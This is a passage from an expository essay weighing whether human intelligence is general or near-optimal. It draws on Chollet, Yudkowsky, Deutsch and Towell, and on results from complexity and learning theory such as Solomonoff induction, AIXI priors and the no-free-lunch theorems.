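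In the same interview, LeCun gave a more useful example, an imagined device that scrambled the points of everything a person saw, always in the same way. No information would be lost, but the person would probably struggle to see anything, because the visual system relies on neighbouring points belonging together. A program designed not to rely on this would learn from scrambled pictures as easily as from normal ones. LeCun can fairly call this a human specialization, but a person who suspected the scrambling could use a computer to work out the pattern and build a second device to reverse it, which is the kind of generality Hassabis and Deutsch have in mind.

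### Whether speed and memory are only a matter of degree

In February 2026 LeCun returned to the dispute with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they confused universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, with general intelligence, which Hassabis uses to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say that people have neither. They also call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, a more doubtful position than LeCun's concession in December.

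Still, Deutsch, Hassabis and LeCun all accept that a brain has limited time and memory and that a machine can have more of both. None of them claims that people perform as well as a mind could. They differ over how much this shortfall matters. Deutsch considers it a difference of degree, because it does not change the range of possible ideas. Hassabis does not think it makes the brain less general. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills, so they would count a large enough difference in learning speed as a difference in intelligence.

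This is partly a disagreement about words, but whether people could add the missing speed to themselves is a practical question. A pencil or a laptop can take over some of the work, but neither makes signals travel faster through the brain, and Patel doubted that the brain's speed and memory could be expanded easily. One commenter in the online discussion accepts that his future self could understand anything if his brain gained new hardware gradually enough. But he doubts that this future self could explain it to him now, just as he couldn't have explained semiconductor physics to himself in kindergarten.

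Until such additions exist, a machine could be far ahead of us without having any idea we could never understand. If it did a researcher's work a thousand times as fast, it would finish a 40-year career in about two weeks. Deutsch wrote in his 2012 essay that even among people, one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most others, although he believes they can all understand the same things.

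## The case that human intelligence is already close to its optimum

François Chollet, who complained in 2019 that AI researchers confuse skill with the ability to learn, is said to think that people already learn almost as well as any learner could. On this view, a machine might think faster and remember more, but it could not be much more intelligent. The claim concerns the limits of learning rather than physical limits.

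### How Chollet measures intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can produce it by building their own knowledge into a program or giving the program almost unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

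Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over a chosen set of tasks. To measure this, he starts from the shortest program that could do a task well enough, which might be 1,000 bits long.

*Priors* (*P*) are the share of the program that the learner's initial design supplies. If the design supplies 400 of the 1,000 bits, *P* is 0.4.

*Experience* (*E*) is the relevant new information that the learner encounters in training, again as a share of the 1,000 bits. Repeated information counts again only if the learner failed to absorb it before, so a slow learner builds up a larger *E*.

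*Generalisation difficulty* (*GD*) is the share of the program that the learner would still lack if it had only its initial design and the simplest program that gets every practice example right. Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would label −0.1 correctly.

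For a single task, the measure comes to roughly this:

intelligence = skill × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

Chollet then averages over all the tasks, giving more weight to the ones people care about.

The ratio has a maximum because a learner that ends up with all 1,000 bits of the solution, without lucky guesses, must have got whatever it lacked at the start from experience. *P* + *E* therefore cannot be much less than 1. Suppose that *P* is 0.4 and *GD* is 0.3. A perfect learner absorbs the missing 600 bits the first time it meets them, so *E* is 0.6 and the ratio *GD* / (*P* + *E*) is 0.3. A learner that has to meet them three times has an *E* of 1.8 and a ratio of about 0.14. No learner with the same starting knowledge and the same practice could do better than 0.3.

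The ratio does not include speed. Chollet says other researchers could add efficiency in computation, time, energy or risk to the definition, but he leaves them out.

### The ball and the tower

Chollet went further in an online post, probably from the spring of 2026, which Alex Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet complains that many people think of intelligence as something that can increase forever, like height, and expect a future AI to have "10,000 IQ". He compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" instead of making a tower taller. Once a ball is very nearly a sphere, more polishing hardly changes it.

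According to Towell, Chollet thinks human intelligence is already close to the optimum. The post also covers the other advantages a machine would have, such as processing speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. Chollet calls these "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools", like notebooks, calculators and databases.

The claim is easiest to believe for puzzles that people solve from very few examples. In 2019 Chollet published a set of these puzzles called ARC. The solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Someone who finds the rule from three examples has little room to improve, because even a perfect learner would need at least one example, and often more, since a single example often fits several rules.

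But most of what people learn takes them far longer. A surgeon trains for years, and nobody knows how little practice an ideal learner would need to reach the same skill. ARC also suits people unusually well, because Chollet designed it around assumptions about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that he thinks people are born with. Someone who learns quickly from three grids might learn much less efficiently where these assumptions don't help.

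### A bound does not show where people are

If people learn at 90% of the maximum efficiency, the best possible learner would be only 11% more efficient than they are. If they learn at 1% of the maximum, it would be 100 times as efficient. In both cases there is a limit to how far a learner could surpass people, so we cannot tell which is true just from knowing that a limit exists.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that there is no prior reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and that researchers might build systems that generalise better than people do. His definition therefore does not commit him to the later claim, which needs its own evidence. Towell cites people's scores of about 85% on ARC and says that AI systems score significantly lower, but by July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the first version of the test. Even when people were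 ahead, their lead was weak evidence that they were near the optimum, because outscoring the AI systems of the time did not show how much better a system could do.

Direct measurement would be very difficult because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task, and Chollet accepts that measuring everything a learner already knows would usually be impractical. For example, nobody knows how many bits it takes to speak Portuguese well, or how many of those bits a baby has at birth.

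In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London describes superintelligence as a system that finds the key features of data and predicts whatever is predictable, both without error. People fall short of this optimum by definition, but Zenil's definition is no better than Chollet's at showing how far.

### Optimal for which problems

People could also be close to the optimum on some problems and far from it on others. Chollet's 2019 paper gives several examples. People shown a map of a few cities can quickly find a nearly shortest round trip, because the task resembles navigation. When asked for the longest trip instead, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms, which is always to go next to the farthest city. People are excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and effectively unable to do it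 in four dimensions.

Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. The human body can climb Everest and swim the English Channel, neither of which our ancestors evolved to do, but it cannot survive on Venus or in most of the rest of the universe. He thinks the mind is general in the same limited way.

Towell uses this point against the comparison to a ball. He argues that evolution rounded the ball only on the sides that mattered to our ancestors, who had to keep track of a few companions, landmarks or steps in making a tool. The "no free lunch" theorem states that all methods of solving problems do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, and he says this guarantees that the other sides are flat.

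The theorem guarantees less than Towell thinks, because nearly all the problems it averages over have no pattern to learn. Chollet had also relied on it in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

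Yudkowsky answers with an example about coin tosses. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession starts at 50% and is updated after each toss. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails give a probability of 151/227, or about 67%. With a 73% coin, the rule does about as well as the specialised program after a couple of hundred tosses, and it can also learn any other bias.

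Laplace's rule still misses many patterns. If the results keep repeating heads, tails, tails, its estimate settles at a one-third chance of heads for every toss, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts each result. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction, a method no real computer could run, above the person. It uses every program that could have produced the data, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and can learn any pattern that a short program generates.

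So one learner can be better than another at almost every problem that has a pattern, while being slightly worse at problems that have none. This answers the theorem well, but it leaves open how far a machine could surpass people. Solomonoff induction is Towell's example of the optimum that Chollet's ratio approaches. Since nobody can build it, the best learner we could build must also fall short of it, by an unknown amount.

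### What a notebook cannot do

Towell considers the claim about tools the weakest part of Chollet's case. The problem, as with Deutsch's similar argument, is that storing information outside the brain does not let anyone hold more in mind at once. Towell puts the limit at about seven variables, so someone who wrote down 500 in a notebook would still miss any pattern that involves all of them.

A hypothetical lamp is wired to a row of 500 switches and lights whenever an odd number of them are on. Someone with a long record of random settings could compare the lamp with any of the about 1.5 × 10^15 sets of seven switches and find no connection. Yet anyone who knew the rule could apply it with a pencil, by going along the row and noting whether the count so far was odd or even. Someone allowed to touch the switches would probably guess the rule quickly, because every flip changes the lamp. A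 small working memory can therefore keep people from seeing a pattern in records, but they can sometimes find it by experimenting and then apply it one step at a time.

In 2019 Chollet was closer to Towell's position. He wrote that the human mind is not suited to tasks that need a large working memory, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers. He added in a footnote that outside tools make people more general, but only incrementally.

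Towell's main example is protein structure prediction. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Predicting the shape from the order of the amino acids is hard because each one affects the others in ways that depend on where the rest are. Biologists worked on the problem for decades, using supercomputers, before Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold succeeded. Towell thinks AlphaFold succeeded because it considers the whole network of interactions at once, which no person can do, even with unlimited paper.

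The example supports his distinction between storage and working memory, since biologists had all the storage they could want and it was not enough. But AlphaFold also calculates much faster than a person, so we can't tell from its success how much of the advantage came from speed and how much from considering everything together. In principle, a person could work through AlphaFold's calculations with a pencil, like those of any program, without ever holding the whole protein in mind.

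AlphaFold is also poor evidence against Chollet's claim about learning. It learned from a large collection of protein structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory, so by his measure it needed a lot of experience to acquire its skill. It does not show that a mind with a larger working memory would need fewer examples.

Chollet could add that people built AlphaFold, which makes it one of the tools that give them a machine's advantages. It gives them the shape of a protein, which they can check by experiment, but according to Towell, no one can follow the reasoning that produced it. The shape may be enough to design a drug, but it doesn't explain why the protein folds as it does. For someone who wants to understand that, AlphaFold is a poor substitute for a mind that could take in the whole problem.

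A larger working memory might also have a drawback. Towell thinks that people form abstract ideas partly because they can hold so little in mind, which forces them to simplify. If he is right, a mind with room for 500 variables might have less reason to look for a simple theory, and might do worse on problems unlike any it had seen. This is a guess, since nobody has built such a mind, but Chollet could reply that a small working memory may be part of what makes people efficient learners.

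### Whether the brain is the bottleneck

If people are already near the optimum, something other than better brains must explain why they can do so much more than people could 10,000 years ago. Chollet gave his explanation in the 2017 essay. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his own summary, which says that our environment, not our brain, is the bottleneck to our intelligence. He argues that most human intelligence is in our civilization, in things like books, computers and other people, and that a machine with a better brain would face the same bottleneck.

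He first argues that minds depend on their surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control eight arms, and children who grow up in the wild without human company never fully acquire language. He infers that changing only the brain can't make a mind much more intelligent.

Yudkowsky replies that human children have always grown up around other people, so evolution did not select for a brain that could develop without them. That does not show that designing one is impossible. He accepts that any learner needs some experience, but notes that the amount might be three days or three decades. He mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go far better than any human in three days, without studying human games.

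The example shows that a machine can sometimes do without human culture. But a program can play millions of games of Go against itself and learn immediately who won each one, whereas a new drug may take years to test. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) likewise says that AI does well where feedback is fast and clear.

Chollet also argues that if the brain were what limits achievement, people with the highest IQs would solve problems that everyone else finds impossible and would take over the world. Mind Matters quotes him asking how many of the roughly 50,000 living people with IQs of 170 or more will solve a problem even a tenth as important as the one James Watson solved when he helped discover the structure of DNA.

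Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also answered the essay in December 2017, agrees with part of this. He says people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, and gives the example of William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who spent much of his adult life in obscurity.

Yudkowsky argues that people differ too little for the comparison to tell us much about machines. Einstein's brain was not 100 times the size of an average one or 10,000 times as fast. He also could not have had a complex mental ability that other people entirely lack. If an ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to build up the ability. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but we would be wrong to conclude from that that no primate could reach the Moon.

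This is a strong reply to the argument from IQ. It shows that we cannot infer the effects of a large difference in intelligence from the small differences between people, but not that a large difference would be as useful as Yudkowsky expects. He says he is testing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

Chollet also wrote that brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky responds by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast, in a virtual world where they have computers but cannot do new physics or biology experiments. He suggests AI research might then go 50 times as fast.

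Amdahl's law, which Sotala applied to parallel processors, gives a rough check on this guess. Thinking a thousand times faster would make research 50 times as fast only if researchers now spend about 98% of their time thinking. If they spend 10% of their time waiting for programs to run, and nothing else changes, research becomes just under ten times as fast. Yudkowsky expects them to switch to smaller and quicker experiments, which would increase the gain again. Even a tenfold gain would mean the speed of human thought is a serious bottleneck, and Chollet could avoid that conclusion only if researchers spent very little of their time thinking.

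Chollet ends the essay by arguing that although civilization has been improving its own tools for thousands of years, science has made only steady, linear progress. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. As a field grows, its researchers need longer training and have to specialize more narrowly, and he expects AI to face similar obstacles.

Yudkowsky broadly accepts this description of recent science, but he blames human institutions and the slow way people pass on what they know. He also objects that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. Barak rejects the description itself. He thinks science has been accelerating because discoveries lead to better tools. Quantum physics, for example, helped engineers build computers, which physicists then used to run simulations. He also thinks that a simulated population of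 average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough, which could be true even if people were already perfect learners in Chollet's sense.

### Kelly's version

Kevin Kelly makes a similar case, asking what evidence we have that humans are not the limit of intelligence. He rejects the assumptions that intelligence can expand without limit and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He argues that human minds are not general-purpose and that AIs will not be either. He also thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

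This last claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are near the top, because there is no single top without a single scale. Chollet avoids the problem by first choosing a set of tasks and then measuring efficiency on them. Kelly would have to do the same, and then show that people perform almost as well as possible on those tasks.

*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, agrees with Kelly that intelligence is not one simple quantity, but maintains that there are levels AI has not yet reached. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2017 reply to Chollet. He wrote that perhaps there is no absolute sense in which a person is smarter than an octopus, but people, unlike octopuses, have nuclear weapons, and a gap of that size between machines and people would matter whatever anyone called it.

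Barak is closer to Kelly on the word "intelligence". He expects some program to reach an IQ of 300, or whatever the highest possible score is, but does not think the number will matter much. He would rather researchers studied how to keep the behaviour of computer systems within set limits, because he thinks there is a real chance that people will build a technology that destroys them, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

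## What universality does and does not show about performance

Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything and LeCun's concession that the brain is Turing-complete are both about what a mind can do in principle. Mathematicians and computer scientists also have precise results on how much time and experience a task takes. These show that two systems capable of the same tasks can differ greatly in how much of each they need.

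### Computers that can run the same programs

Any universal computer can imitate any other. A laptop can imitate a games console by running an emulator, a program that works out what the console would do at each step. The laptop gets the same result as the console but may take much longer.

There is no limit to how much longer one universal computer can take than another to run the same program. Suppose an engineer alters a laptop so that it pauses before every step, starting with a billionth of a second and doubling the pause each time. The laptop is still universal, because it will eventually finish any program that an ordinary laptop would finish. But the pause before its sixtieth step lasts about 18 years, and the pause before its ninetieth lasts longer than the universe has existed.

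An ordinary choice of method can also produce a huge gap in speed. A simple way to sort a list is to compare every item with every other, which takes about *n*² steps for *n* items. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the two sorted halves, which takes about *n* log₂ *n* steps. For a billion items, the simple method takes about 10^18 steps and merge sort takes about 3 × 10^10. A computer running a billion steps per second would need about 32 years for the simple method and 30 seconds for merge sort.

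Merge sort's advantage grows with the length of the list. It is about 100 times as fast as the simple method for a thousand items and 33 million times as fast for a billion. Even on a computer a thousand times as fast, the simple method would need 12 days to sort the billion items.

Hardware can produce an even larger gap when the method is the same. A person with a pencil can carry out the calculations of a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token takes a trillion operations and each operation takes her ten seconds. Working without sleep, she would need over 300,000 years to produce one token, which is about as long as our species has existed. A reply of 500 tokens would take her nearly 160 million years.

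In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that gaps like these are too large to dismiss as practical details. One of his examples comes from a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. A computer can always determine whether a mathematical statement has a proof of a given length by checking every string of symbols of that length. For proofs of 1,000 binary symbols, there are 2^1000 strings, or about 10^301. The universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer has checked them all. A program that only lists and checks strings could therefore prove every theorem with a proof that short in principle, but it would be useless for doing mathematics in practice.

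Aaronson makes the same point about conversation. He assumes, generously, that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one of them is satisfied that the other is conscious. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable reply at each point, and a computer could converse convincingly by looking up its replies. The table is finite, so the task is computable, but the table would not fit inside the observable universe. He concludes that anyone who thinks computers cannot pass for human must argue from limits on time and memory, because computability alone does not support the claim.

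*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, applies this reasoning to the idea that people could understand whatever an AI could, because both are Turing-complete. An ant with galaxies full of notebooks and billions of years might come to understand human civilization, but no such ant will exist. The comparison is a little unfair to people, who, unlike ants, can follow written instructions. But it shows why being able in principle to understand whatever a faster mind can might be worth little to someone with only one lifetime.

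### Learners that arrive at the same predictions

Learners can differ in the same way, but in how much data they need as well as how much time. For example, a program might learn to predict house prices from ten measurements, such as floor area, age and distance from the nearest station. One method, called *nearest neighbours*, finds the most similar houses among those already sold and averages their prices.

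In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that this method is a universal learner. As the number of past sales grows, the program must average over more neighbours, but those neighbours must make up a smaller and smaller share of all the sales. Averaging over more neighbours reduces the effect of chance in individual prices, and the growing data make even the furthest neighbour a close match. With enough sales, the program's predictions get arbitrarily close to the best possible ones, whatever the true relationship between the measurements and the price. Statisticians call this property *universal consistency*.

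Stone's result is an example of convergence in the limit, so it includes no promise about how many sales are enough. To get one, we have to assume something about the problem. If small changes in the measurements never cause large jumps in price, and there are *d* measurements, the error after *n* sales shrinks roughly as

*n*^(−2/(2 + *d*))

Error here means the average squared difference between the program's predictions and the best possible ones.

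A *linear* method starts with a much stronger assumption, that the price is just a weighted sum of the measurements. It has to learn only the weights. If there are *p* weights and the assumption is true, its error shrinks roughly as

*p*/*n*

The exact figures also depend on constants, such as how noisy the prices are. If we set these constants to one, with *d* = 10 and *p* = 10, nearest neighbours needs about 10^12 sales to reduce its error to 0.01, while the linear method needs 1,000. For an error of 0.001, the figures are 10^18 and 10,000, so the ratio between them grows from a billion to a hundred trillion.

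Nearest neighbours is so slow because few houses are similar on all ten measurements. If we divided the range of each measurement into ten equal parts, there would be 10^10 combinations, and most would be empty until the program had seen billions of sales. The linear method avoids this problem because every sale, however unusual the house, helps it estimate the same ten weights.

But the linear method stays ahead only if its assumption holds, or nearly holds. Suppose a large garden adds a lot to the price in the suburbs and almost nothing in the centre. No weighted sum can express this, so the linear method's error will stop falling at some point, however many sales it is trained on. If it stops at 0.05, nearest neighbours will eventually overtake it, though not until about 64 million sales. When data are scarce, a method with a wrong assumption can still be much more accurate than one with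 none. With 1,000 sales, the linear method's error would be 0.06, compared with 0.32 for nearest neighbours.

The linear method is not a universal learner, but it can be part of one. A program could set aside some of the sales as a test, try both the linear method and nearest neighbours on them, and use whichever predicted better. This program would need perhaps a few thousand sales if prices really are a weighted sum, and otherwise it would predict almost as well as nearest neighbours alone. Both the program and plain nearest neighbours are universal, yet on some problems nearest neighbours needs hundreds of millions of times as much data as the program.

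### What the data determine and what a learner can find

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proved a result that shows more generally how a prior saves data. Aaronson explains it with a learner that sees examples labelled yes or no and has to find the rule behind the labels. The learner starts with a finite list of possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all the examples. If |*H*| is the number of rules on the list, and

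*m* = (1/*ε*) ln(|*H*|/*δ*)

is the number of randomly chosen examples, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the chosen rule will be right about at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of future cases.

The number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, so it can choose among a vast number of rules with a modest amount of data. To be 99% sure of finding a rule that is at least 99% accurate, a learner with 2^1000 possible rules needs about 70,000 examples. If its prior narrows these to 2^20 rules, or about a million, it needs about 1,850. But a universal learner has to allow for rules so varied that they can fit every possible labelling of arbitrarily large sets of examples, and then no number of examples chosen in advance is enough for every case.

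Valiant's result assumes that the learner finds a rule that fits the examples, and Aaronson stresses that this can be the hardest part. For example, a yes-or-no rule might depend on a secret 256-bit key, as in modern encryption. There are 2^256 possible keys, so by the formula about 18,200 examples are enough to determine the rule to 99% accuracy. But if encryption is as secure as experts believe, no practical method can find the rule from those examples, and trying every key would take about 10^77 attempts.

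So the limit of learning can be far beyond what any real learner could achieve. This matters when measuring people against a perfect learner, as Zenil does. People fall far short of perfection on the encrypted rule, but so would any machine we could build.

The formula also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the examples. Aaronson considers this the most serious drawback, because the assumption holds for a student who revises with last year's exam paper but not for a scientist like Einstein, who predicted things unlike any yet observed. He calls developing a mathematical theory of that kind of learning an outstanding open problem. Until somebody solves it, formal results about learning rates cover only part of what people mean by intelligence.

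### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction, introduced by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is the most general predictor mathematicians have defined, and Yudkowsky ranked it above any human learner. To predict a sequence of zeros and ones, it gives each program that could be producing the sequence a starting weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. It discards programs that produce a wrong digit and uses the remaining weights to calculate the probability of each possible next digit.

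The predictor's main strength is that its total error is limited. Suppose a deterministic program of 1,000 bits produces the sequence, and the predictor always chooses the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The weights add up to no more than 1 at the start, so after 1,000 mistakes at most 2^(−1000) is left. The true program's own weight is 2^(−1000), so it is the only one left and the predictor makes no more mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever.

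A similar limit holds for sequences that are partly random. The error on each digit is the squared difference between its predicted and true probabilities. The expected total error over the whole sequence is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true probabilities. For a 1,000-bit program, that is at most about 350 over an unlimited number of predictions, so the errors must shrink towards zero. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies the method for long sequences with short descriptions.

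No real computer can carry out the method, because some programs run forever without producing the next digit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones will. A computer can improve its estimate of the weights by running more programs for longer. But there is never a way to know how close the estimate is, because a short program that has produced nothing so far might still produce the right digits later.

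The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a related method that a computer can run, at least for problems where it can check an answer. *Levin search* runs every program at once and gives each *L*-bit program about 2^(−*L*) of the running time. If an *L*-bit program can find and check the answer in *t* seconds, Levin search will find the answer within about 2^*L* × *t* seconds. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) calls Levin search an optimal way to approximate Solomonoff induction.

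Levin search is "optimal" only in the sense that its running time grows no faster with the size of the problem than that of the best program. This is because the factor of 2^*L* is fixed for any particular program, however large the problem becomes. But the factor can be enormous. If a 20-bit program could solve a problem in one second, Levin search, which has to find that program, might take 12 days. If the program needed 50 bits, about as many as six typed characters, the search might take 36 million years.

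### How much depends on the starting language

The length of the shortest program also depends on the language it is written in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares a random number of 1,000 digits with a row of 1,000 nines. The row of nines has a much shorter description in any ordinary language. But someone could invent a language in which a single letter stood for the random number, which would then have the shorter description.

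For Solomonoff induction, the language is the choice of universal computer. Mathematicians have proved that changing the computer changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, because a program for one computer can run on another through an emulator. If the emulator takes 50,000 bits, or about six kilobytes, the change adds at most 50,000 bits to any description, and at most 50,000 to the number of mistakes the predictor might make on a sequence with no randomness.

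Making 50,000 extra mistakes is trivial over a trillion predictions, but a guarantee of no more than 50,000 is useless for a learner that will make only 10,000 predictions in its life. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) point out that even without a change of computer, the error limit is uninformative if the shortest program has more bits than there are predictions to make. Two universal predictors will eventually agree, but over the amount of data in a human life, the one with the better starting language could be far ahead throughout.

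One natural answer is to require an unbiased language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests the basic instructions of a computer processor, since anyone who built the random number into a new language would have to spell it out again when translating that language into those instructions. This rules out the crudest tricks, but processors differ too, so somebody still has to choose one. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt to find a natural universal computer mathematically, by comparing how long a program each computer needs to imitate the others. It failed because the quantity it was meant to find does not exist.

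### Universal agents with bad priors

A poor starting language does far more harm to a system that has to act. Hutter defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method to predict the results of each possible action and then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is incomputable. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's behaviour depends almost entirely on its prior, although many researchers had taken it as a model of perfect intelligence.

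"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a *dogmatic prior*, which gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed set of habits. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to "hell", where its reward is zero forever. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If this world has 99% of the weight, the agent expects at most about 0.01 from breaking a habit, because it would get nothing in the 99% case. It will keep to its habits if it expects them to bring more than that.

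The agent never discovers its mistake, because the imaginary world and the normal one look the same as long as it keeps to the habits. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent receives a reward for every digit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI would keep predicting only a third of the digits correctly, although it could get half right by tossing a coin.

AIXI was also supposed to have the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Hutter and Shane Legg proposed in 2007. The measure averages an agent's reward over every computable environment, giving simpler ones more weight. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can get close to the lowest possible score if it and the measure use different universal computers. An agent that does nothing gets close to the highest possible score with another choice of computer.

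Leike and Hutter call the computers behind these results unnatural, and no sensible designer would choose them. Such contrived cases don't show that real agents are likely to behave this way. In 2013, Tor Lattimore found that making the agent explore partly solves the problem. Over time, his version's average performance approaches the best possible, whichever universal computer it uses, but only because it sometimes takes actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

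The results show that a universal prior does not make an agent intelligent. It guarantees that a predictor's errors will eventually shrink, but not that an agent that sees only the consequences of the actions it takes will ever behave well.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

A learner's success depends heavily on its prior, which might suggest that no prior could be better than another overall. Towell and Chollet both drew conclusions of this kind from the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search problems in 1997.

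A small case illustrates the theorem for learning. If each of eight sealed boxes either contains a coin or is empty, there are 256 possible arrangements. A learner opens six boxes and has to guess about the other two. Whatever it finds, four arrangements remain, one for each way of filling the last two boxes. If we count all four equally, every way of guessing gets an average of one of the two boxes right, so a learner that looks for patterns does no better than one that assumes the opposite of every pattern it sees.

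The general theorem extends this result to any number of boxes, counting every possible arrangement equally and scoring learners only on the boxes they have not opened. In the version for search, all methods of looking for the best option do equally well on the same average, provided they never check the same option twice.

The result depends on averaging equally over all arrangements, almost all of which have no pattern. An arrangement with a pattern has a program much shorter than a plain list of its contents, and there are too few short programs for most arrangements to have one. Fewer than one in a million arrangements of a given length have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the list.

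*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the assumptions built into neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, fit that structure well. The paper adds that universal methods like Solomonoff's show that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from data with simple patterns. The claim about real problems is empirical, not a theorem, but it is hard to doubt because people could not have learned anything in a world without patterns.

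The theorems prove that no learner can succeed without assumptions, but they do not rule out the kind of learner Yudkowsky described in his reply to Chollet, which loses only where there is no pattern. How much better than people such a learner could be depends on how much structure the world has beyond what people already exploit, and the theorems do not show how much that is.

### Whether hard problems limit useful performance

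Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has also been used to argue the other side, that a machine could have far more computing power than us but achieve only slightly more. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, says that the time needed for most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. If each extra item doubles the time, a machine a thousand times as fast as a person can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

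Gwern replies that the most alarming results apply only to someone who insists on a method that finds the exact best answer in every case, even the worst. Most people need much less. The travelling salesman problem, for example, probably has no fast general method. Yet programmers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

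Sometimes a programmer can use a known feature of the data. Merge sort works by comparing items, but if the items are whole numbers in a limited range, a program can put them straight into numbered bins and finish in about *n* steps. Sometimes it is easier to change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so the owner puts barcodes on the floor. Gwern also points out that the board game Go is at least as hard in theory as the travelling salesman problem, yet machines play it far better than people.

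He quotes Aaronson's related point that even if some problems have no fast solution, this limits brains as much as computers, so we can't infer from it which is better. To surpass us, machines would need only better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

Gwern's examples are strong evidence that a problem can be very hard in the worst case and still leave plenty of room for useful improvement, but they do not show that this is true of every hard problem. In a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI*, one commenter objects that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when researchers study approximate answers to average cases. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or people can do. Online banking depends on codes that are hard to break in typical cases, not just the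 worst ones, and an approximate answer is usually no use for decrypting a message.

Understanding can also matter more than computing power, and sometimes a person has it when a machine doesn't. Aaronson gives the example of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each. A person compares the two numbers and sees at once that this is impossible. When he wrote in 2011, standard logic programs tried one arrangement after another, and mathematicians had proved that for many methods of this kind, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

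There may be other problems that are as hard for us as the pigeon problem was for those programs, and that a better mind would solve as quickly as we solve that one. Or we may already have found most of the shortcuts that exist. Both possibilities are consistent with the brain and the computer being universal.

### When there is nothing left to gain

Sorting is one of the few tasks where we know how much room for improvement remains. A list of a billion different items can be in any of about 10^8,565,705,523 orders, and each comparison of two items can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Any method that relies on comparisons therefore needs about 28.5 billion of them to sort a randomly ordered list. Merge sort needs no more than about 30 billion, so no other such method could beat it by more than about 5%. The simple method runs on the same universal computer but takes 10^18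 steps, 35 million times the minimum.

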